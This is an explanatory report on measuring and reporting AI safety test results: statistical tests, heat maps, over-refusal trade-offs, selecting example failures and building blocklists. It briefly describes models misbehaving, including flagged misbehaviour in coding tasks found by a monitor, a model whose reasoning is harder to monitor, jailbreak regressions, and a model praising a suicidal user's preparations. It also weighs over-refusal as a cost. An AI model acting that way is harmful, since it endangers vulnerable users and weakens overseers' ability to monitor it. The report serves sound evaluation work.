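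Pairing does not make a comparison reliable when a category has very few failures. Suppose the new version fails on only two of the six self-harm prompts that the old version failed on, and on no others, so the rate falls from 3% to 1%. All four prompts that changed favour the new version, but two equally safe versions would split four changed prompts this unevenly 12.5% of the time (the mid-p method gives 6.25%). A test of this size could easily fail to distinguish a real two-thirds reduction from chance.

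A small test can also miss a large regression, which is a result that gets worse in a new version. OpenAI reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on hate in tests with images, but that the regression "is not statistically significant". Chance could explain the result, but the model may still have become worse. Readers would need the confidence interval for the difference to judge how large the regression could be.

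Miller gives a formula for planning a test that is large enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

Here v is the variance of the difference between the two marks on each prompt. In the invented example v is about 0.05, so detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about 980 independent prompts, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 3,900.

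When failures are rare, the precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures observed. OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 matched coding tasks and used a monitoring program to flag serious misbehaviour. The program flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the interval for that reduction is roughly 30% to 69%. This is wide for such a large test, but chance is still a poor explanation for the difference.

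A judge that makes different mistakes on two equally safe versions can also make them look significantly different, and adding prompts makes the false difference look more certain. In simulations, Arawjo found that significance tests on an automated judge's uncorrected scores produced too many false findings, even when the judge agreed closely with people. For several measures of agreement on numerical ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, closer agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

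### Checking many categories at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 19% for the four policy areas in the invented example and 64% for a report with 20 categories. A team that searches a long table for the worst change will therefore often find a "significant" regression in a model that is as safe as before.

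The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with four areas, each needs a p-value below 1.25%. Šidák's correction gives almost the same threshold, 1.27%, and Arawjo recommends it for intervals that must all hold at once. For p-values, Arawjo prefers stepwise methods such as Shaffer's or Romano and Wolf's, which are less likely to miss real differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the results a team declares significant. Suppose the p-values for the four areas are 0.005, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.60. The method compares the smallest with 0.0125, the next with 0.025, the third with 0.0375 and the largest with 0.05. It finds the largest p-value that is below its limit, then counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. Here, that makes three significant results. Bonferroni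 would count only the first.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied this method to its main tests and labelled the rest exploratory, reporting their p-values without correction. This separation is also useful in safety reports, as long as the team decides which tests belong in each group before seeing the results. Otherwise the team could move an unwelcome regression into the exploratory group, or leave out tests that found nothing to make the correction milder.

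Every correction makes real regressions harder to detect, and in a safety test a missed regression may do more damage than a false alarm. A developer could therefore respond to an uncorrected alarm by running fresh prompts in that area before deciding anything. An apparent regression caused by chance will usually disappear in the new sample. In the invented example, about 1,100 independent self-harm prompts would reduce the margin of error to one percentage point.

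## Tables and charts that report safety rates

In the invented example, the model responded safely to 92% of 1,000 adversarial prompts. A report that gave only this figure would be accurate, but it would leave out the higher violation rate for harassment and hate. Readers would expect about one prompt in twelve in that category to produce a violation, when the test found one in six (16.7%).

A table by policy area shows where the model fails. It should give counts and confidence intervals as well as rates, because a violation rate of 3% could come from 6 failures in 200 prompts, with an interval of 1.4% to 6.4%, or from 60 in 2,000, with an interval of 2.3% to 3.8%. The order of the rows also affects what readers notice. Sorting by violation rate can put harassment first and self-harm last, although a failure on self-harm may do the most damage.

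Readers tend to compare all the numbers in a row, even when the numbers describe different systems. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table of capability scores with Fable 5.2 in the first column. In three rows on cybersecurity and protein design, that column contains scores for Mythos 5.2, a model with more restricted access, and the Opus 5.5 scores come from tests without safeguards. On one of the cybersecurity tests, each company's scores are based on different tasks. Anthropic states all this in labels and footnotes, but someone who copies the numbers into a slide could easily omit them.

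### Heat maps of policy area and attack type

Suppose the developer also recorded how each prompt approached the model: as a direct request, through role-play or with a disguised purpose. The 80 failures might divide like this:

| Policy area | Direct request | Role-play | Disguised purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2 of 150 (1.3%) | 7 of 100 (7.0%) | 3 of 50 (6.0%) |
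| Harassment and hate | 12 of 150 (8.0%) | 36 of 120 (30.0%) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Fraud | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 9 of 80 (11.3%) |

A heat map shows failure rates for each type of attack and subject as a grid of coloured cells, with darker colours for higher rates. In this example, role-play about harassment accounted for 12% of the prompts and 45% of the failures. Disguised requests caused most of the failures in fraud, so a fix aimed at role-play would prevent few of them.

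The colours do not show how many prompts each cell contains. Role-play about fraud would look reassuringly pale at 5%, but that is one failure in 20 prompts, with an interval from 0.9% to 23.6%. Printing the counts in the cells avoids this problem. The darkest cell also needs some caution, because the highest of twelve uncertain rates is often high partly by chance. In this example, the gap between the darkest cell and the others is too wide to be due to chance, but when the rates are closer together, a different cell may be the worst in a retest.

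A heat map that gives untested cells the same colour as cells with no failures makes gaps in testing look like successes. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises in which organisations had attacked generative models. Some testers with limited time kept returning to one area because harmful output was easy to get there, and more complex risks may have gone completely untested.

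### Curves of failures against attempts

A curve can show how the share of harmful goals an attacker achieves rises with the attempt budget. The ranking of two models can change as the budget grows. Suppose model A fails 40% of the time on one prompt in five and never on the rest, while model B fails 4% of the time on every prompt, with independent tries. With one attempt per prompt, the attacker succeeds on an average of 8% of prompts against A and 4% against B, but with more attempts A's rate levels off at 20% while B's approaches 100%.

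| Tries per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4% |
| 5 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 20% | 34% |
| 50 | 20% | 87% |

Model B fails half as often as model A on a single try, but model A is safer from the sixth try onwards. A developer worried about casual misuse might prefer B, while one worried about persistent attackers should prefer A. If a report gives the failure rate for only one number of tries, that number determines which model looks better.

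These curves can look more precise than they are. A curve that counts every goal achieved so far can never fall, so even a test with only 20 goals produces an orderly rise. A shaded confidence interval would show the uncertainty. The curve also averages over policy areas, so it may level off at 10% because the attacker has achieved nearly every goal in one area and almost none in the others.

A model's results can also depend on its reasoning effort, the amount of thinking it does on a problem. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows performance as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. Safety results may need to be reported the same way, since reasoning mode substantially changed one xAI model's results in Cisco's tests.

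### Before-and-after bars and the choice of scale

Paired bars show whether a new version fails less often overall, but not whether it fails on prompts the old version handled safely. In the earlier comparison, the old version failed on 80 prompts and the new one on 60, but 15 of those 60 were new failures. If several of the 15 concerned self-harm, the new version might be worse where failures matter most. Splitting the new version's bar into repeated and new failures would show the 15.

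The scale of a chart's axis can make the same change look trivial or enormous. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a rise in the safety rate on indirect prompt injection from 96.23% to 99.79%, which is a gain of 3.6 percentage points and an 18-fold fall in failures. On a chart 10 centimetres high with an axis from 0% to 100%, the two safety bars would differ by less than four millimetres. If the axis started at 96%, the second bar would be about 16 times as tall as the first.

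A bar chart of the failure rate, with an axis that starts at zero, would show the 18-fold fall. It is the better choice here because successful attacks cause the damage. At these rates, 10,000 such queries would result in 377 successful attacks on the old model and 21 on the new one.

Rounding makes ratios between failure rates unreliable when the rates are very small. OpenAI gives Astra a score of 99.99% on tests in which users try to override higher-priority instructions. Rounded to two decimals, that score could stand for a failure rate anywhere between 0.005% and 0.015%, so a ratio based on it could vary by a factor of three.

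A relative change also means little without the starting rate. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic says it reduced unnecessary safety blocks by around 55% compared with Fable 5.1 in early testing. The share of legitimate requests blocked could have fallen from 10% to 4.5%, or from 0.2% to 0.09%. The first drop would mean 55 fewer blocks per 1,000 legitimate requests, and the second would mean about one fewer.

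### Plotting safety against over-refusal

A developer can reduce unnecessary refusals by letting more harmful answers through, so a report should give the rates of both. To measure over-refusal, testers write legitimate requests on the same subjects as the adversarial prompts, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose, and count how many the system refuses. They must run both sets of prompts with the same safeguards on. If a team measured safety with its filters on and over-refusal with them off, its results would include the harmful answers the filters prevent but omit the legitimate requests they block.

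The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports on violative requests, which break Anthropic's rules, and then on benign ones, with a harder, experimental set of each kind. Like OpenAI, Anthropic developed new safety tests because models were nearing the maximum score on the old ones. Two models could both score almost 100% on the ordinary sets, while the harder sets showed that one complied with too many harmful requests and the other refused too many legitimate ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to a few partners, the same four tests appear in an appendix because ordinary conversation mattered less for that release.

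A plot can show both rates at once, with one point for each version of a system. Suppose the invented model refused 15 of 500 legitimate requests, and the developer then tried two changes:

| Version | Safety rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 3% |
| Stricter refusals | 95% | 9% |
| Retrained model | 94% | 2% |

The retrained model is a Pareto improvement on the original, meaning that it is better on at least one measure and worse on neither. The stricter version is not, because it gains three points of safety but refuses three times as many legitimate requests. It is slightly safer than the retrained model, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a failure does and how many legitimate users the system would turn away.

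OpenAI uses a chart of this type to show that Astra is a Pareto improvement on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. The company also says Astra is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats to its answers. A count of refusals would miss those caveats, so testers who care about them need a judge that also scores helpfulness.

The plot also helps readers tell a better model from a more cautious one. Making a filter stricter normally raises both the safety rate and the over-refusal rate, while better training can improve one without worsening the other. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports that the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance. Such an adjustment may restore the safety rate just by making the models refuse more. Over-refusal rates from before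 and after the change would show how much it affected legitimate users.

Each point is an average over policy areas, so this plot can hide a weak area, as the 92% headline does. A developer could draw a separate plot for each area where it has enough prompts of both kinds.

### Comparisons and corrections in system cards

OpenAI's cards show why the company warns against comparing scores between them. In a card for a preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI scored only whether the model's output broke a policy, while in the Astra card it also counted the model's actions. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted a public jailbreak test and removed examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. If the invented developer removed 500 of its 1,000 prompts because no version had failed on them, the same 80 failures would give a violation rate of 16% instead of 8%. One GPT-5.2 model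 scored lower than its predecessor on the jailbreak test, and OpenAI traced some of the errors to the automated grader.

Comparisons between companies are even harder. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without system safeguards, while Anthropic includes safeguards in its results for Mythos Preview unless it says otherwise. A higher score for Anthropic's model could therefore be due more to the safeguards than to the model.

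Developers also revise scores after publishing them. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a health test, because it had run the earlier evaluation with the wrong configuration. It had already removed a chart from another section to reduce confusion. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 two days after publication, replacing "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures and changing the effort level given for one result. It also lowered one of Opus 4.6's web-search scores from 83.97% to 83.73% after improved software found three more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way.

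These corrections are small, and most concern capabilities, but a wrong setting or label could distort a safety rate just as easily. Both companies list their changes by date, so readers can tell which version of a figure they have. An internal report that informs a launch decision should do the same, because a manager may still be using last week's copy.

### What different readers need

An engineer needs the heat map, the individual failures and a list of prompts whose results changed between versions. An engineer who sees only the overall score could accept a change that fixes 35 failures but introduces 15 new ones, because the violation rate still falls from 8% to 6%.

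The policy owner, who is responsible for the wording of the safety policy, needs rates for each rule, the severity of the failures and the cases on which raters disagreed. Over-refusal rates by area would show where a rule is too broad. An overall score of 92% might persuade the policy owner that the policy works even if raters can't agree on what the harassment rule forbids.

An executive needs to know what decision to make, how bad the worst area could plausibly be and what the testers did not test. The overall score could lead an executive to conclude that 8% of customers will see harmful content, although the test prompts were much harder than those in ordinary use. It could also make the product look less safe than a competitor's that scored 95%, although the competitor used easier prompts or tested with its filters on.

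OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra summarises the card in seven points, almost entirely in words. Its only test figures come from a comparison on matched coding tasks, in which Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as its predecessor. Executives should hear about unfavourable findings, and the overview includes one, that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But it describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injections without giving a rate. A bank deciding whether to let the model read customers' emails would want to know Gray Swan's estimate that attackers succeed in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts.

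### A specimen one-page report

When Feffer and colleagues reviewed their six exercises, which involved models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, they found no standard procedure for reporting results. Organisations had published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases. System cards have become much more detailed since then, but the questions that Feffer and colleagues proposed are still useful for a shorter report. They ask, for instance, which version the testers attacked, which safeguards were in place, who is responsible for the fixes and how anyone will check that the fixes work. A one-page report on the invented example might look like this:

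| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System tested | Release candidate 3 of the assistant, at its normal temperature |
| Layers on | Trained refusals only, with no system prompt, blocklist, filters or monitoring |
| Prompts | 1,000 adversarial prompts, written separately, in four policy areas |
| Attempts | One response per prompt |
| Judge | A prompted language model with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.03, estimated from 540 human labels |
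| Overall violation rate | 8.0% (95% interval 6.5% to 9.8%), or about 5.8% after correcting for the judge's errors |
| Self-harm | 3.0% (1.4% to 6.4%) |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.0% (2.3% to 6.9%) |
| Harassment and hate | 16.7% (12.9% to 21.3%) |
| Fraud | 6.0% (3.5% to 10.2%) |
| Worst area | Harassment and hate, especially role-play: 30.0% (22.5% to 38.7%) |
| Over-refusal rate | 3.0% of 500 legitimate requests (1.8% to 4.9%) |
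| Known gaps | No repeated attempts, long conversations or languages other than English; judge's errors in each area unknown; share of similar requests in real use unknown |
| Requested decision | Postpone the public release until the safety engineering lead has fixed the harassment failures and an independent team has tested the fix on new prompts |

The rates for each area are uncorrected because the developer has measured the judge's errors only for the whole test. The report gives violation rates instead of safety rates, so a reader can see at once that the violation rate is more than five times as high for harassment as for self-harm.

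The lines on the system and its layers may need more detail for some products. In most of Anthropic's applications, a cybersecurity request that triggers Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and a biology request goes to Claude Opus 5. A test of Fable 5.2 with those safeguards on would partly measure the other two models, so the report should name all three. API customers must configure this fallback themselves, so results from a test of the consumer product may not apply to their version.

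The developer should also request only a decision that the evidence supports. The harassment rate is high enough to justify working on that area first. But the developer switched the filters off for the test, so it can't show whether the finished product would be safe enough with them on. The developer would have to run the same prompts through the complete system before asking an executive to approve the release.

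## Choosing example failures to show decision makers

The one-page report on the invented model gives a violation rate of 30% for role-play about harassment. An executive who reads it won't know whether the model wrote schoolyard teasing or racist threats. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a study of models working as agents, raises the same objection to benchmark scores. A model that succeeds 75% of the time could be failing at random or systematically, and its failures could be recoverable or catastrophic. Under Google's guide, the final report should include examples of problematic failures, but the judge in the invented example flagged 80, and an executive might read only eight of them.

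### Typical, worst, diagnostic and boundary examples

A typical example shows what most failures look like. For the invented model, it might be a response that plays a school bully and mocks a classmate's weight. The worst example shows how much harm a single failure could do. In it, the model might reassure someone who is describing preparations for suicide. A diagnostic example shows what caused a failure, and a boundary example shows a response that the policy neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids, such as a comedian's joke about accents. A report should label each example with its kind, because readers may otherwise mistake the worst case for a typical one.

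A good diagnostic example is often a pair of requests. If the model refuses a direct request for an insult but writes the same insult when told to play a character, the role-play is the likely cause. Causes are harder to find when agents fail, because the mistake may have happened many steps before the final failure. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment banking tasks, therefore used a language model to find the earliest step where the agent did something clearly wrong. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of how agents' failures develop, did not treat an error as the cause of the final failure if the agent had recovered from it.

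Boundary examples are easy to find wherever several people have rated the same response. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people to provoke its models into harmful answers. Three reviewers then rated the success of 1,000 of these attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so some disagreement was inevitable. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* who gets to define problematic behaviour, and showing the split cases to the policy owner raises that question with them.

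### Three ways to pick eight failures

The simplest method is to draw eight of the 80 failures at random. On average, five will come from harassment and hate, which has 50 of the 80. Self-harm has six, and the chance of drawing none of them is:

(74/80) × (73/79) × … × (67/73) = 52%

Drawing failures at random is a good way to find typical examples, but only 23% of draws include all four policy areas, and only 10% include the worst failure.

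A stratified draw takes a fixed number of failures from each area, such as two. It covers every area but misrepresents how common the failures are. Each harassment example stands for 25 failures, and each self-harm example stands for three. The report should print those counts beside the examples. *PrefixGuard* used a stratified draw of 125 failed runs from each of four benchmarks, which had between 365 and 2,318 failures. Each sampled run stood for about three failures in the smallest benchmark and about 19 in the largest.

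The team can also pick by severity. Suppose that reviewers rank all 80 failures and that the top eight are four on self-harm, three on violence and one on fraud. The three methods then give these selections:

| Method | Self-harm | Violent wrongdoing | Harassment and hate | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw (average) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Two from each area | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Eight most severe | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

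Someone who saw only the eight most severe failures would not learn that the model has a problem with harassment. For a launch decision, two or three of the most severe failures and a few chosen at random would probably be more useful than eight of either kind.

These methods all start from the judge's 80 flags, of which 28 were false alarms. A random sample of eight flags would contain about three false alarms on average, and only about one such sample in 40 would contain none. Even the six self-harm flags could all be wrong. Someone who knows the policy should therefore read each response before anyone presents it as a failure. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) also combines automated sorting with human review, partly because a language model may rationalise its own verdicts.

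The team can put all 80 flagged responses in random order and have a reviewer read down the list until she has confirmed eight failures, which takes about twelve readings on average. The report should also state how many responses she rejected, so that readers have a rough idea of how often the judge flags responses wrongly.

### Grouping failures by similarity

A team can group similar failures and show decision makers examples from each group, instead of choosing examples by policy area. A policy area can contain several unrelated problems, and the same problem can cause failures in more than one area.

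The first step is to turn each failure into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An embedding model does this, giving similar texts similar vectors. Ganguli and colleagues used vectors from inside one of Anthropic's models to map all 38,961 attacks in their collection, including unsuccessful ones. They used a method called UMAP to reduce each vector to two numbers, then plotted each attack as a point on a flat map, with brighter colours for more successful attacks. They read attacks from different parts of the map and named the groups by hand. Some groups were unexpected, including subtle requests for misinformation and attacks about animal abuse.

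Vectors based on the prompt alone tend to group failures by subject. To group them by cause instead, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, had a language model describe what was wrong with each answer, then made the vector from the question and that description together. A wrong answer about chemistry and one about history could then fall into the same group if the tested model had overlooked the word "not" in both questions. Their method covers questions with verifiable answers, but a safety team would have to rely on someone's account of why a response was harmful, which is less certain.

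The second step is clustering. A common method, k-means, starts with k provisional centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats both operations until the groups stop changing. Someone still has to choose k. One guide is the silhouette score, which compares a case's average distance to the rest of its own group (a) with its average distance to the nearest other group (b):

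silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used this score to group 51,693 responses that an automated judge had marked as making a user's crisis worse. The responses came from four models in simulated conversations based on 18 reported cases of harm. The researchers found 15 groups, ranging from 431 to 11,430 responses. The boundaries between such groups can be vague. When the researchers clustered their 2,160 scenarios, the best top-level split scored only 0.273.

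The third step is to name the groups. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave a language model 10 to 15 representative responses from each group and asked for a label. The model gave three of the 15 groups the same label, "Minimizing Emotional Distress", though their contents differed. In one, most responses concerned psychosis and treated users' experiences as coincidences, while another mostly concerned addiction. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of models working together, avoided vague names by forbidding generic words such as "verify" and "communicate". In *BankerToolBench*, people reviewed the groups and decided what each one includes and excludes.

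Last, the team chooses what to show from each group. The centre that k-means finds is an average, not a real response, so the team shows the response closest to it. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) notes that a related method, k-medoids, always uses a real case as the centre. A central response shows what the responses in a group have in common but can make them look more alike than they are.

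Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) address this problem in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*. They call representative cases prototypes and add "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, their method calculates a quantity called the witness function for each case x:

witness(x) = average similarity of x to all the cases − average similarity of x to the prototypes

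A large positive value means that many cases resemble x but few of the prototypes do. *SAMOSA* (2025), a study of how to select data for labelling, cites this work and reports that people in a pilot experiment classified examples most accurately when they had both prototypes and criticisms. The experiment did not involve launch decisions, but showing an outlier beside the central case takes little extra effort. Huang and colleagues go further and pair failures at the edge of a group with the most similar prompts that the model answered correctly. Each pair can also serve as a diagnostic example.

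The report should give each group's size, but size does not measure importance. The smallest group that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found, with 0.8% of the responses, contains answers that treat a depressed user's talk of departure and finality as normal. A random sample of eight harmful responses would miss this group about 94% of the time. Size also depends on how the testers worked. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks in Ganguli and colleagues' collection, and some of them repeatedly filled in one template because they earned more by working faster.

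The number of groups also matters. *ProbeAgent* (2026) generated 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures by agents, or one for every two or three failures. That much detail may suit an engineer but is more than an executive could use. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a tool that keeps splitting groups of failures until each is specific enough for a developer to act on. A team could give engineers the final groups and executives the larger groups from an earlier split.

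A page of examples for the invented model might begin with this table, followed by the responses themselves. The reviewer has confirmed 52 of the 80 flagged responses as failures.

| Kind | Example | How the team chose it | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Playing a school bully, the model mocks a classmate's weight | Central case of the largest group | 29 of 52 failures |
| Worst | The model reassures a user who describes preparing for suicide | Highest severity rating from two reviewers | 1 of 52 |
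| Diagnostic | The model refuses a direct request for an insult but writes it in role-play | Matched pair of prompts | 11 of 15 pairs tested |
| Boundary | A comedian's joke about accents | Reviewers disagreed | 5 of 52 |

### What examples add and how they mislead

Reading examples can reveal that a test is faulty. *Introducing Docent* reports that InterCode, a test of programming agents, lacked some software packages that GPT-4o tried to use. Adding them raised the model's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so about 30% of its apparent failures came from the test setup. InterCode measures ability, but a safety test can have similar faults.

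Examples also show how severe a failure is. The label "Minimizing Emotional Distress" sounds mild, but one response with that label came after a simulated user at risk of suicide told Google's Gemma model that she had set her bills to pay automatically, written down her passwords and left the deed to her home in a folder for her niece. Gemma praised this as practical and responsible. Readers who didn't know she was at risk could mistake the exchange for sensible advice on household paperwork, so an example should include enough of the conversation to show why the response was dangerous.

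Vivid examples can also mislead, because extreme cases are easy to remember and can therefore seem common. Changing Minds' *Biased sampling* uses a 1980 experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett to illustrate how readily people judge from a very small, biased sample. The researchers gave people a story about a woman on welfare, telling some that she was typical and others that she was not. If executives judge the same way, they may treat one terrible response as the norm even when it is labeled "worst".

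Whoever picks the examples may have an interest in the decision. An engineer who wants more time for repairs could show eight of the 20 severe failures, and a product manager who wants to launch could show eight of the 60 milder ones, both using only genuine examples. Before publishing their attacks, Ganguli and colleagues listed a similar risk, that outsiders would pick out the nastiest ones to generate bad press for Anthropic.

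Printing a random sample beside the chosen examples would help with some of these problems. In the invented test, five random flagged responses would include at least one false alarm 89% of the time, so a reader who saw them with the reviewer's verdicts would probably notice that the judge makes mistakes. The sample would also show how mild most failures are. It would not cover rare, severe failures, so the chosen examples are still necessary, and one shocking case could still dominate a meeting.

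A random sample is also easy to manipulate, because nobody can tell from the result how many times the team drew. About 9% of random draws of eight would contain none of the 20 severe failures, so a manager who kept redrawing would get such a sample after eleven tries on average. *PrefixGuard* put the failures in a fixed order by running their identification numbers through a hash function, a formula whose output looks arbitrary but is repeatable. The sample could then grow from 25 to 125 runs per benchmark without discarding any of the first 25. A safety team could publish its formula before the test, or let the recipient of the report choose the numbers.

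### What the EU code asks developers to submit

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks developers for both random and chosen samples of their models' behaviour. These rules apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for very large-scale harm. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results independently, and must supply more if the Office asks. The report must also include any record of a model's behaviour that materially informs the understanding of a risk. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that developers can decline to sign the code and show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

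The code's five samples come from all of an evaluation's results, not only the failures. In the invented test, five random responses would include no flagged failures 66% of the time, and the AI Office would need 36 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Five samples are enough to show what the prompts look like and whether the answers make sense, but a developer that wants to show how its model fails should add a separate random sample of failures.

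### Redaction, privacy and disturbing material

Some failures are too dangerous to print in full. If a model has given working instructions for a weapon, the report can replace the technical steps with a short description and an expert's opinion on how complete and accurate they were. Executives lose little, since few could judge the instructions themselves. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether even their testers knew enough about weapons and chemistry to judge such instructions. The prompt may need redaction too, because others could repeat a published attack that still works.

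Redaction also makes errors and exaggeration harder to detect, so a second qualified person should compare the redacted version with the original, which the team can keep in a restricted archive. The EU code lets a developer send the AI Office a redacted Model Report only when national security law requires the redactions.

Examples can expose private information even when no real user took part in the test. Ganguli and colleagues found 916 attacks that sought personal details such as addresses and identity numbers. Some of the addresses in the model's answers were invented, but the researchers could not easily check whether the identity numbers were real. They used a pattern-matching filter to remove possible personal information from the public data and checked a sample of the results by hand, but they warn that such a filter makes mistakes.

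Deleting names from real users' conversations is often not enough to protect their identity, because a job, a town and an unusual event may together identify someone. A team can instead write a new conversation that shows the same failure, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did when they varied the age, sex and income of the people in their 18 cases. Even then, identifying details can remain. One case concerned a 35-year-old man in Florida who was attached to a chatbot called Juliette, and a simulated scenario about a 16-year-old girl kept the chatbot's name. The man's story was already public, but the same mistake with a private conversation could reveal whose it was.

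Readers may also find the material distressing. Ganguli and colleagues gave their reviewers specific warnings, let them preview and skip each conversation, and encouraged them to take breaks. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. These reviewers had chosen the work and could skip conversations, whereas an executive may open a report without expecting a graphic threat. The report can describe each example in a sentence and put the full text in an appendix with a warning.

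## Turning failures into blocklists and filters

Examples show decision makers what went wrong, but engineers also need to know what would have stopped each failure. In the invented example, the judge flagged 80 responses, 28 of them by mistake, and a filter trained on those 28 would block acceptable answers. When reviewers disagree about a response, as with the comedian's joke about accents, the policy owner should settle the rule before anyone builds a safeguard based on it.

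### Matching failures to repairs

The right repair depends on what a safeguard would have to recognise in order to stop the failure.

| What identifies the failure | Suitable repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed string | Blocklist | The web address of a known scam |
| A recognisable class of content | Filter | Instructions for making a weapon |
| The context | Fine-tuning | An insult that would be fine in a novel but not in a message to a classmate |
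| A dangerous tool or permission | Access limit | An agent that can make payments without approval |

An output filter would suit most of the failures on violent wrongdoing. Instructions for hurting people look much the same whether the user asked for them directly or through role-play, so a classifier that scores the answer has a good chance of catching them.

Fraud is harder to filter, because a message asking a customer to confirm a payment could come from a bank or a criminal. Nine of the 12 fraud failures followed requests with a disguised purpose, so the developer would mainly need fine-tuning, which can train the model to consider the whole conversation. A blocklist could still catch the addresses of known scams. If the finished product could send emails in bulk, restricting bulk sending to verified accounts would limit the damage from any fraudulent messages the model still wrote.

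For harassment, the obvious fix is fine-tuning on role-play, where most of the failures occurred. A short blocklist could block slurs in the meantime. A filter would probably help less here than with violence, because Google warns that classifiers can be inaccurate on hate speech. Self-harm also needs fine-tuning, because a filter can withhold a bad answer or replace it with a standard message but can't write a supportive one.

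Engineers can add a blocklist entry within minutes, while training and checking a new version of the model takes far longer. So a team might use a crude block for a few weeks and remove it once a better fix is ready.

### How a blocklist works

The software first normalises the text, converting different ways of writing the same thing to a single form. It changes capitals to lower case, removes extra spaces and invisible characters, and replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones. It then compares the result with every entry on the blocklist. An entry can be a word, a phrase or a regular expression, which is a formula for a pattern such as sixteen digits in a row. If anything matches, the software rejects the request or withholds the answer.

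A blocklist's matching rule matters as much as its entries. If "kill" matches anywhere in the text, the system will reject a question about job skills. Matching only whole words avoids this but still blocks a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. Before adding an entry, a team can run it on a sample of ordinary requests and count the innocent matches. The team should also record who added each entry and why, so that someone can later judge whether to remove it.

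Blocklists work best on strings that have almost no legitimate use in the product, such as a scammer's web address or, in a children's app, a slur. They take almost no compute to run, give the same result every time and are easy to explain to a user who complains.

The main weakness of blocklists is that they catch only the wordings someone has listed. Suppose that 12 of the 50 harassment failures contain one of five slurs. Blocking answers with those slurs would lower the harassment violation rate from 16.7% to 12.7%, but the other 38 failures would get through because they use ordinary words. A user whose answer was blocked could also ask again and get an equally cruel one without the slur.

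### Microsoft's image generator in March 2024

Microsoft had both problems, innocent matches and incomplete coverage, with its image generator, Copilot Designer. On 6 March, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to US regulators and the company's board about how easily the tool produced harmful images (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Jones had tested it for several months and accused Microsoft of refusing to take it down despite repeated warnings, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*.

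Microsoft then changed the tool to block prompts including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The tool also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations.

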